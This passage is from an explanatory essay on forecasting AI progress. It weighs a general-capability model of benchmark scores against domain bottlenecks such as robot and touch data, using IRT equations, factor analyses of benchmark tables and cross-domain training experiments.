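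The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AI lacks symbol manipulation, meaning the use of explicit rules that apply in the same way to anything, as the rules of arithmetic apply to numbers of any size. He argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that without it, larger models would remain unreliable. The same year he offered Elon Musk a bet that AI would not manage three of five tasks by 2029. The tasks included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. By late 2026 AI was much closer to translating proofs than to cooking. Marcus could reply that proof checkers such as Lean are symbolic systems, so a language model that uses one is the hybrid he recommended. Testing that reply would require specifying in advance which combinations count as hybrids.

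Karpathy agrees that some abilities are missing, such as learning on the job. According to the summary in *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (ishankhire, 2026), these abilities will not emerge from bigger models and more reinforcement learning, and will need new algorithms.

### Moravec's paradox

Most of these arguments point to physical work as the slow domain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. His explanation, now part of what people call Moravec's paradox, was that evolution had refined seeing and moving for about a billion years, while abstract thought, "the thinnest veneer of human thought", was perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

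In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) argues that a skill's evolutionary age isn't enough to explain why it is hard for AI. Basic communication is ancient, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Where both conditions hold, evolution has had the time and the pressure to find very efficient learning algorithms. AI's learning algorithms are worse, so it needs far more data to compensate.

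This reading also explains why hard skills look easy. When evolution has pushed a skill close to its limit in everyone, people differ little in it and assume it is simple. From this, Erdil derives a forecasting rule that the bigger the gap between the best people and the typical person after equal training, the sooner AI should automate the task. In December 2024, he expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and research early, along with software engineering, digital art and parts of senior management, and the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. Mathematics and software have gone as he expected, but AI was already improving quickly at both when he wrote, so management is a better test of the rule.

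The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox altogether. Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that nobody has tested it. A test would take a sample of all tasks and plot how hard each is for people against how hard it is for AI. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them. They ignore thousands that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and many that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. With those removed, the remaining tasks are bound to show a negative relationship between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI.

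Narayanan also thinks the paradox has misled people about both reasoning and robotics. Because of it, they expect superhuman reasoning in open-ended fields such as law, where there is no quick way to check millions of arguments. They also feel reassured that robots will improve slowly. But computer vision was a standard example of a task that is easy for people and hard for machines until neural networks transformed it around 2012.

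The selection problem is serious for the paradox as people usually state it. Erdil's version could avoid it, because variation among people can be measured without knowing anything about AI. Someone could test this version by choosing tasks at random, ranking them by that variation and seeing which ones AI masters first. Until then, the evolutionary argument is a plausible reason to expect physical skills to lag, but little evidence of how long they will.

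### How long a bottleneck lasts

Few of these critics think the lag is permanent. Goldberg expects general-purpose robots eventually, but said in the Robot Report interview that they would not arrive within ten years. Brooks thinks the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away, and in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* he says that usable robot dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Tedrake, who argued for data in the Atlanta debate, said that solving robotics may take decades. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karpathy put AGI about a decade away and called the remaining problems difficult but tractable.

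So the disagreement with Amodei and Aschenbrenner, who expect robots to lag by only a few years, is partly about dates and partly about what has to happen in the meantime. The second part depends on whether money can remove the bottleneck or a new discovery is needed.

Vendors already sell human video for robot training. An industry expert cited in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) said that an hour costs about 100 yuan to film and another 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. At those prices, Goldberg's 877 million hours would cost between 530 and 700 billion yuan, or very roughly $75 billion to $100 billion. Demand is already large. According to 조 (2026), in *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화*, one American customer of the video-analysis company Twelve Labs wants at least 7.3 million hours analysed a year. At that rate, Goldberg's total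 would take that customer 120 years. Cheaper equipment also helps. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* notes that a mobile robot kit with four arms now costs about as much as one research arm used to.

Developers can also pay to create many of the missing scores. Karpathy told the Sequoia Capital audience that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, for instance by having a panel of language models judge writing.

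Touch data is harder to buy. The Huxiu panel thought sensors were the limit, and one early dataset contained about 3,000 hours. Companies can pay engineers to build better sensors, but if Brooks is right, they also have to find out what to record. Goldberg describes accurately simulating how objects are handled, and recovering exact finger movements from video, as grand challenges, so solving them is more like making a discovery than building a better sensor. The mechanisms that Chollet, LeCun and Marcus want would, by definition, have to be discovered.

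Forecasters can estimate when spending will fill a gap by extending trends in cost and volume. They have no comparable method for predicting a discovery, which could come next year or in 30 years. They also may not know whether a domain needs more spending or a discovery. In 1988 researchers already had most of the ideas behind deep learning and were waiting for suitable chips, as Narayanan points out, but computer vision seemed to need a new idea.

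## The two views as models, and where their predictions differ

Writing the two views as equations produces numbers that later results can contradict.

### General capability and difficulty

The general-factor view already has an equation. Epoch AI uses it to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each AI model. Applied to a single domain, it reads:

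p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- p is the model's success rate in the domain, from 0 to 1.
- θ (theta) is the model's general capability.
- b is the domain's difficulty, on the same scale as θ.
- a is the steepness, or how quickly success rises as θ passes b.
- exp(x) means the number 2.718 raised to the power x.

The success rate is 50% when θ equals b, close to zero when θ is far below b, and close to 100% when θ is far above it, so the curve is S-shaped. With a steepness of 0.2, success is 10% when θ is 11 points below b and 90% when θ is 11 points above. The threshold, where success starts to rise steeply, is therefore a little below b.

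Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitting the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models. They interpret steepness as the spread of difficulty within a benchmark. If all its tasks are about equally hard, a model that can do one can soon do nearly all of them, and the curve is steep. They used a single number for capability because it was the simplest option, and they acknowledge that no single number fully describes a model.

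Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Real benchmarks differ in steepness. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4o (index 129) solved 6% of a set of practice problems for a mathematics contest and o3 (index 144) solved 84%, which implies a steepness of about 0.29. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a small Llama 2 model (index 98) scored 17% and GPT-4 (index 126) scored 92%, which implies a steepness of about 0.15.

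### A limit set by the domain's own input

The domain-bottleneck view needs only one change. Replace θ with the lower of θ and r, where r is the level of the domain's own input, such as robot data or touch sensors:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(min(θ, r) − b)))

Comparing r with θ requires a common scale, so r is the highest general capability that a model can use in the domain, given the available input. If r is 120, a model with a capability of 150 does no better in that domain than one with a capability of 120. If a domain needs several inputs, the scarcest one sets r.

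The minimum is a strict rule, and in practice a clever model might need less data. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) describes two alternatives from psychological testing, one softer and one stricter. In a compensatory model, the test-taker's skills add up, so a strong skill can make up for a weak one. In a non-compensatory model, each skill has its own probability of being sufficient, and the probabilities multiply. In the paper's example, a student who doesn't understand equations cannot solve x/5 + 3/10 = 2x, however good they are at fractions. Multiplying is stricter than taking the minimum. If θ and r both equal b, the minimum rule gives 50% and multiplication gives 25%. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) describes the same two forms for language models that make plans.

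There is also a formula that slides between full compensation and none. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combines a model's scores in n domains, s₁ to sₙ, like this:

M = ((s₁ᵏ + s₂ᵏ + … + sₙᵏ) / n)^(1/k)

If k is 1, M is the ordinary average. As k falls, the lowest scores count for more, and as k goes towards minus infinity, M approaches the lowest score. Fourati applied this to scores for ten cognitive abilities. On the ordinary average, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%. On the geometric mean (k = 0), they scored 0% and 16%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so its geometric mean would also have been 0% if Fourati had not replaced scores of zero with a tiny positive number. The measured progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore depends heavily on how far strengths may offset weaknesses.

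### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. The steepness is 0.2, and θ and r are both 20 points below b today. General capability rises 15 points a year, and the domain's own input rises 3. The 15 is close to the real pace, since Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best models gained 14 points per year. Nobody has measured r for any domain, so the 3 is a guess at slow progress.

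| | General-factor equation | Bottleneck equation |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| After one year | 27% | 3.2% |
| After two years | 88% | 5.7% |
| Success reaches 50% | after 1.3 years | after 6.7 years |

For example, after one year θ is 5 points below b. Multiplying 5 by 0.2 gives 1, so success is 1 / (1 + 2.718), or 27%. In the bottleneck equation, r is still 17 points below b, which limits success to 3.2%.

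Suppose that at the end of the first year someone releases a large dataset that adds 15 points to r. r is then only 2 points below b, while general capability, θ, is 5 points below b. θ therefore becomes the limit, and success jumps from 3.2% to 27%. A dataset twice as good would have had the same immediate effect. Three months later θ overtakes r, so r becomes the limit again, and success reaches 50% about 1.7 years from the start.

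A softer rule gives results in between. If the average of θ and r determines success, the rate is 10% after one year, 40% after two years, and 50% after 2.2 years.

Someone can accept the bottleneck equation and still expect a short delay. The equation can describe Aschenbrenner's forecast that automated researchers will solve robotics, in which case r rises slowly only until AI takes over the research. If r rose 3 points a year for two years and then 15 points a year, success would reach 50% after 2.9 years, instead of the 6.7 years it would take at a constant 3 points a year.

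### Why today's scores don't settle it

Both equations give 1.8% today, so a test today could not distinguish them. Last year's results would not help either. One year earlier in the example, θ is 35 points below b and r is only 23 points below, so general capability is the limit in both equations and both give 0.1%.

Chance makes this worse. If a robot succeeds at 2 of 100 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. With a steepness of 0.2, those rates are 17 points of capability apart, which is more than a year of progress in the example. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is sensitive only to capabilities close to that difficulty. Ho and colleagues had this problem with the newest and hardest benchmarks, on which most models scored near zero. The difficulty estimates for those benchmarks were therefore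 very uncertain and probably too high.

A low score also doesn't show how capable the model already is. The bottleneck equation gives 1.8% when r is 20 points below b, whether θ is also 20 points below b or 30 points above it. If θ is 30 points above, better general models won't help, but new data would help more. In the example, the dataset at the end of the first year would raise success to 40% instead of 27%.

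### Observations that can separate the views

Four kinds of evidence are more useful than a current score.

| Observation | General-factor view predicts | Domain-bottleneck view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Pace after a jump in general capability | Lagging domains near their thresholds soon improve | Little changes where the domain's own input is the limit |
| Response to domain data, with the same general model | Small gains | Large gains until general capability becomes the limit |
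| Transfer, meaning improvement caused by training in another domain | Broad gains, even in dissimilar domains | Gains mainly where domains share the missing input |
| Effect of one remedy | One general advance helps several lagging domains | Most domains need separate remedies, at unrelated times |

The pace after a jump is easy to misread because a new model usually differs from the old one in more than general capability. For example, its developer may also have added data for that domain. A cleaner test is to train an old and a new general model on the same robot data, run both in the same robot, and compare their success. If the newer model does much better, the robot data were not the only limit on performance.

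Testing the effect of added data can also mislead. In the worked example, 15 extra points of r raised success to 27%, but another 15 would have done nothing at that point. Someone who saw only the second result might conclude that data don't matter. Researchers can check this by repeating the test with a stronger general model. Data can also raise general capability, so a gain in the domain supports the bottleneck view only if unrelated domains don't also improve.

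A remedy shared by several domains also doesn't clearly support either view. Better touch sensors might help with laundry, cooking and surgery at once, but they would still be an input specific to physical work. The missing-ingredient view predicts that several domains could jump together if they all lack the same mechanism. The jump should follow the invention of that mechanism, and making existing models larger should not produce it.

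Research on human tests suggests which AI systems would best distinguish the two views. Tamano and colleagues describe earlier studies that simulated test results in which students needed every skill, then fitted both kinds of model to them. The compensatory model fitted almost as well, especially when students who were good at one skill tended to be good at the other. The two models differed clearly for students with one strong skill and one weak one. The AI equivalents are a very capable general system with almost no data for the domain and a weaker system with a great deal. If every developer improves general capability and domain data at the same time, it will be hard to tell from their results which mattered.

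### When developers pay for each domain

Benchmark scores can rise together even if models have no shared underlying ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can improve models only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires completely separate work, and developers pay for all of it because customers want models that can do everything. AlphaGo, which could only play Go, fits the contingent world, while the early language models that overtook specialised systems fit the deep one.

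The bottleneck equation shows why benchmark scores look much the same under both views. If each domain has its own r, and spending raises every r by 15 points a year, each domain will follow the curve of the general-factor equation exactly, as long as θ stays at least as high as every r. A single number fitted to the scores will then work well, but it will measure how much developers have spent on all the domains.

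Developers spend heavily on training for particular kinds of work. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on reinforcement learning environments, in which models practise tasks. Such spending is better evidence for the contingent world than the scores are, but it isn't conclusive. Epoch AI points out that developers might buy these environments even if the resulting skills generalise very well, which is roughly how Amodei explains the purchases.

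In the deep world, a domain improves even if developers neglect it, whereas in the contingent world it stays where it is until someone pays to improve it, even while the index rises. Progress in the contingent world could still be fast and broad, but only while developers had the money and could get the right data.

Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and testing whether scores on it rise with general capability. Outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they cannot be sure that a benchmark qualifies. There is also a selection effect, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract attention. A fair test would choose the tasks before anyone knew how models performed on them.

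### The problem of units

Capability has no natural unit. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' original scale and 150 on the published index, much as the same temperature has different values in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The choice of unit alone doesn't change the predictions, because the steepness can be adjusted to match when the whole scale is stretched.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues, more fundamentally, that even the relative sizes of gaps come from an assumption. With a steepness of 1, a model that scores 88% on a benchmark is two units above its difficulty and a model that scores 27% is one unit below, so the models are three units apart, but only on this particular curve. IQ has the same problem. Psychologists traditionally ranked people's test scores and fitted the ranks to a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from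 130 to 145 by definition, and nobody has shown that the two steps are the same increase in intelligence.

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. The data don't establish this, because Ho and colleagues found that a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted the scores as well as the S-shaped curve did.

The choice of curve matters a lot for forecasts. On a straight line as steep as the S-curve at its midpoint, success rises 5 percentage points for each point of capability. The same 1.8% success rate today would then put the model 9.6 points below b instead of 20. In the worked example, the general-factor equation would predict 50% success in about eight months instead of 16, and the bottleneck equation would predict it in 3.2 years instead of 6.7.

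The essay also argues that benchmarks change along with the models. People design new tests to tell the best current models apart, and from 2024 onwards many of those tests involved reasoning, which the newest models were built to do well. Some of the apparent speed-up in mid-2024 might therefore come from the change in tests. If analysts stop assuming that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, they can still use the scores to rank models but not to measure how far apart they are.

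Several conclusions hold despite this objection. Stretching one part of the scale and compressing another changes the values of θ, r and b but not their order, so if r was lower than θ, it still is, and a model that had reached b still has. The bottleneck equation's central claim, that only the scarcer input matters, therefore doesn't depend on the units. Neither do the results of experiments that measure success directly, such as new data raising a robot's success rate from 3% to 27% while the general model stays the same. Researchers can also compare how two lagging domains respond to the same new model without knowing how large an advance it was.

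Statements about distance and speed are less secure. It may be meaningless to say that laundry is 20 points away, or that capability is rising at a steady 15 points a year. Stretching part of the scale also changes the average of θ and r that the softer rule uses. Forecasters are safer predicting success rates on particular tasks and using the index only to rank models.

The domain's own input is even harder to measure than general capability, because nobody has an index of r. Without one, believers in bottlenecks can say that r is too low when a domain lags and must have risen when it catches up. They can make their view testable by stating in advance which input is needed and how much of it, in ordinary units. For example, they might predict that no robot will successfully fold a mixed basket of laundry half the time until developers have trained one on a million hours of touch recordings.

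## Whether benchmark scores reveal one underlying ability

The index equation assumes that one number, θ, describes how capable a model is. Researchers have checked this by compiling tables of models' scores on different tests and measuring how closely the scores correlate. In almost every table, models that do well on one test do well on most others, so one number summarises the scores fairly accurately. It is less clear what that number measures, or whether it predicts performance in domains the tables leave out.

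### How principal component analysis works

Most of these studies use principal component analysis or factor analysis, a closely related method. This invented table shows four models' scores, in percent, on three tests.

| | Mathematics | Coding | Reading images | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 20 | 25 | −1.8 |
| Model B | 40 | 60 | 15 | −0.8 |
| Model C | 60 | 40 | 35 | 0.3 |
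| Model D | 80 | 80 | 45 | 2.3 |

An analyst gets from the scores to the last column in three steps:

1. Put the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Model A's 20% in mathematics becomes −1.34. A hard test then counts as much as an easy one.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 if the scores rise in perfect step and 0 if they are unrelated. Mathematics has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other tests, and coding and reading images have a correlation of 0.4.
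3. Find the weights that make the weighted sum of the scores differ as much as possible between models. Here they are 0.64 for mathematics and 0.54 for each of the others. The weighted sum is the first component.

The first component accounts for 78% of the variation in this table. The analyst then repeats the third step on the remaining variation. The second component, coding minus reading images, accounts for 20%, and Model B scores highest on it.

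Psychologists call it a positive manifold when every pair of tests has a positive correlation. In 1904, Charles Spearman found this pattern in people's scores on mental tests and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained it. Psychologists still disagree about whether general intelligence is a real mental capacity or only a convenient summary.

If all pairs of k tests have the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is:

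share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With three tests and the invented table's average correlation of 0.67, this gives 78%. A large first component is therefore mostly a restatement of the correlations between the tests and does not explain them.

Factor analysis instead sets aside the variation in each test that no other test shares, so percentages from the two methods are only roughly comparable.

### How many abilities the studies find

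One of the earliest studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, or abilities: comprehension (33% of the variation), predicting text (31%) and reasoning (17%). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, which is hard to explain if models have only one ability. However, 29 models is a small sample for this method, and the three factors fitted the scores poorly.

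*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a much larger sample and found one dominant factor. It examined 591 models on 12 tests chosen to represent four abilities: reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40 to 50% in people, and the only other factor was a smaller one for knowledge and reading.

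None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, so the general factor's share may be too high. The lack of spatial tests can't be the whole explanation, because in people even verbal tests alone correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 on average. Ilić and Gignac also left open whether the factor was intelligence or "achievement", meaning skill acquired in training. Achievement would be little help in lagging domains where models have had no relevant training.

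Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind Epoch's index. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and every test had a positive weight on it. The second component was on the borderline of what random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at long computer tasks but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Burnham named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models.

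Epoch AI also compared tests in pairs and found a median correlation of 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. The small gap is evidence for a general ability. Still, a correlation of 0.68 means the ranking on one test accounts for only about 46% of the variation in the ranking on the other (0.68²). Some pairs also had as few as five models in common.

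Two studies used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores among 156 models on 10 tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used 12 tests, four of which imitate paid professional work or customer service. The first component accounted for 79% of the variation among the 96 model versions with complete scores.

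The number of factors also depends on the analyst's rule for deciding which ones are real. Zhu kept one factor. Maimon and colleagues, whom Zhu cites, used a looser rule on 60 models and 44 tests and found eight.

The ADeLe Team, researchers who develop an alternative method, give a more basic reason for the disagreement. Factor analysis detects only abilities that differ between the models in the table. An ability that all the models have, or all lack, produces no factor. For example, suppose someone adds a laundry test to the invented table and all four models score zero. Because the scores don't vary, they can't be correlated with the other scores, and the analyst has to leave the test out. Factor analysis is therefore least informative about the domains that lag most.

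They instead choose 18 abilities in advance, including attention, reasoning and several kinds of knowledge, and rate how much of each a question demands. They then compare those demands with a model's record to predict whether it will answer correctly. Given one question that GPT-4o got right and one that it got wrong, the method rates the first as more likely to be answered correctly 85% of the time on kinds of task it had not seen, and 88% of the time on kinds it had. Guessing would achieve 50%. So a list of abilities can predict results on new tasks quite well, at least when the tasks are written questions.

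### Whether reasoning models split the factor

The general factor might weaken as developers specialise. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for this by separately analysing models from four periods. All the models had taken the same four tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
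| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second factor may have appeared, separating models that search deeply from those that recall broadly, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it.

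Scores from only four models on four tests support very little. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so even random scores would give a first component that explains roughly 60% of the variance on average. The best models were also scoring above 90% on several of the tests by then, so the remaining differences between them were mostly chance. When Krakauer kept the earlier models in the analysis and added new ones in order of release, the first component never explained less than 90% of the variance. Zhu's much larger table from July 2026, well into the era of reasoning models, also has a dominant first component.

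Krakauer also removed the first component from a set of five tests and found that the 10 remaining correlations averaged −0.24, with 7 of them negative. The first component gave the five tests nearly equal weights, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, which alone forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The negative average is therefore not evidence that specialised abilities compete with each other. The positive correlations are more informative, such as those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and coding (0.53).

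### Physical and perceptual tests

Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) provide the best evidence on whether physical skills belong to the general factor, in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*. They collected scores for 51 models on 12 tests that developers use for robotics and spatial reasoning. In ten of the tests, the model answers multiple-choice questions about images or video, such as what a robot could grasp. In the other two, it points to a place in a picture, such as a free spot on a table.

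The first component of these 12 tests accounted for 55% of the variation. Navasardyan and Davtyan then calculated a separate general score from nine tests that were not about physical or spatial understanding, including science exams and document reading. Among the 32 models with enough results, this score had a correlation of 0.95 with the first component. The variation shared by the physical tests therefore mostly reflected general capability.

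But the physical tests also measured narrower skills. When Navasardyan and Davtyan removed the influence of the general score, the average correlation between these tests fell from 0.49 to 0.25. The correlation between the two pointing tests barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.80, so pointing seems to be partly a separate skill. Special training also made a large difference. On a shorter set of four tests, a small Tencent model trained for physical tasks ranked sixth, just ahead of Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro.

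*Embodied4C* (2025) describes a similar general component in tests of reasoning about physical settings. GPT-5 ranked near the top, and OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements, ranked near the bottom. This ranking is a good reason to count reasoning about physical scenes as part of general capability, but it is a poor guide to how well a model can handle objects, because OpenVLA's developers built it to move a robot arm, which GPT-5 was not designed to do.

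Some visual tests may correlate less with other benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but a strong one (0.87) with scores on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. These figures suggest a separate ability for visual puzzles, but the samples are small. With ten models, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, and the second comes from only six models. When they combined the matrices with tests of spatial memory and of adapting to changed rules, the overall score correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks.

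None of the 12 physical tests measured whether a robot completed a task. These tables contain almost no such results, partly because most language models have never controlled a robot. The studies therefore cannot show whether success at a task like folding laundry would correlate with the general factor.

### Why scores might rise together

Newer AI models are better at almost everything, so a table that includes models from 2019 and 2025 would show strong correlations between benchmark scores even if different skills improved independently. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, taller children tend to know more words because both height and vocabulary increase with age.

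Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. Removing the date trend reduced the factor's share of the shared variation from 75% to 60%, although the uncertainty range included no reduction. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models on five tests, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. So the general factor partly reflects newer models doing better across the board, but some models also do better across the board than others of the same age. Removing the trend may overcorrect, because it also removes any real improvement in general ability over time.

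Model size causes a similar problem. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation across 19 reasoning tasks. Kearns thinks this factor mostly reflects size. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the pattern.

Kearns also ran an analysis that included model size and found two large factors, which explained 41% and 36% of the shared variation, instead of one dominant factor. But nearly the same two factors appeared when the analysis left size out and only replaced straight lines with S-shaped curves, so the choice of curve seems to have split the factor, not the adjustment for size. The number of abilities researchers find can therefore depend on the same arbitrary choice of scale that makes distances between models uncertain.

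Developers also know which tests customers and journalists will look at, and they train for many of them, so correlations fit both the "deep" world, with one underlying ability, and the "contingent" world, where developers pay for each skill separately. Model D in the invented table could be best at everything because its developer either improved a general ability or bought good training data for mathematics, coding and images. The scores, the correlations and the 78% would be the same in both cases.

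Burnham took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Claude models have since become much better at mathematics, but Anthropic may have trained them heavily on it, so the improvement does not settle the question.

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* used scores from more than 1,500 models on six tests and adjusted for many of them being modified versions of the same base model. The analysis produced a causal chain from general problem-solving to following instructions to mathematical reasoning. This claim is more specific than a correlation, but it still rests on assumptions about existing scores. Training a model on one skill and testing it on another would show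 more directly whether the first improves the second.

### What a general factor lets a forecaster predict

A forecaster can use the general factor to fill gaps in the tables. Zhu tested this by hiding each of the four professional benchmarks in turn and predicting its scores from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and using three factors raised this to 81%. A new model that leads on most existing tests will probably do well on another similar test.

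It is also reasonable to expect scores on a new kind of test to correlate positively with scores on existing ones. Researchers have added professional tasks and questions about physical scenes to their tables of exam scores, and nearly every pair of tests has had a positive correlation. But models complete all these tests by giving answers, writing code or taking actions on a computer. Expecting the same pattern for robots means assuming that physical work is like these tests, which people who believe in domain bottlenecks deny.

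Forecasters cannot work out how soon a domain will catch up with people from a correlation alone, even a very strong one. Halving every image score in the invented table would leave the correlations unchanged but put AI much further behind. In the index equation, the correlation shows that success rises with θ, but not how large b is. To estimate b, forecasters need scores from the domain itself, including some well above zero.

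The factor also comes from comparing models with each other, not with people, so contest mathematics and grid puzzles could both correlate strongly with general capability and still leave a gap as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's three standard deviations.

The general factor supports forecasts of how well models will answer questions about laundry. A model that leads on today's benchmarks will probably also be better than its rivals at explaining, from a photograph of a laundry basket, which clothes to wash together. We would need results from robots to forecast that the same model will also fold the clothes better.

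## Whether training in one domain improves others

Correlations between benchmark scores cannot isolate the effect of training in one subject, because the models being compared differ in many ways. Researchers can isolate it by training a copy of a model on one subject, leaving everything else unchanged, and giving both versions the same tests in other subjects. Any difference beyond chance must come from the added training. The general-factor view predicts gains even in dissimilar subjects, while the domain-bottleneck view predicts them mainly in subjects that lacked the same input.

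Since 2025, several groups have tested whether training language models in one domain improves them in others. Training on mathematics often helps with other written tasks, but the gains are uneven, and they are smallest on the kinds of problem that are probably rarest in a model's training data.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They trained copies of it on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. With reinforcement learning, the copy earned a reward for each correct final answer. With imitation, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning, the copy learned to reproduce solutions written by a larger model. These are some of the scores, in percent:

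| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

After reinforcement learning, every score rose. Huan and colleagues summarise the gains with a transferability index, which divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. The index was about 80% for other reasoning tasks. But the same improvement raises the index more when the starting score is low, and without the planning test, where the score rose sixfold, the index would be about 15%.

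That rise probably exaggerates what the model learned. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same untrained model scored 54.3% on the same planning benchmark. The model could evidently do much of the planning already, and may have lost marks in the earlier study because of how it presented its answers.

The 2026 study also repeated the mathematics training, with less encouraging results. Planning rose to 66.1% and programming from 29.4% to 35.3%, but tool use fell from 30.9% to 22.7% and instruction-following from 66.2% to 59.6%. When the researchers trained Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, on the same problems, tool use rose by nine points and planning fell by four. Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions, so the two models differed in prior training as well as design. Even so, a forecaster who knew only the training data could not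 have predicted which skills would improve.

*Breaking Barriers* (2025) tracked a model during reinforcement learning on mathematics. After 100 steps, its accuracy had risen by 1.7 points on mathematics and fallen by 0.3 points in other domains. The gap kept widening until the model had completed roughly one pass through the training set.

### Which domains needed their own data

A different group trained on six domains in turn. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, took 3,000 problems from each of these:

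- mathematics
- programming
- science
- logic puzzles, including ARC-AGI grids
- simulation, which means predicting what a program will do without running it
- questions about tables

Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5 on each set of problems and another copy on all 18,000, then tested every copy on every domain. They did this with both the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions.

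Training on other domains improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, but logic, simulation and table tasks needed training data from their own domain to improve much. Training on other domains helped with easier mathematics and programming tests, but helped much less with harder contest problems and almost not at all with ARC-AGI. The model trained on all the domains did about as well in each one as the model trained only on that domain, and sometimes better.

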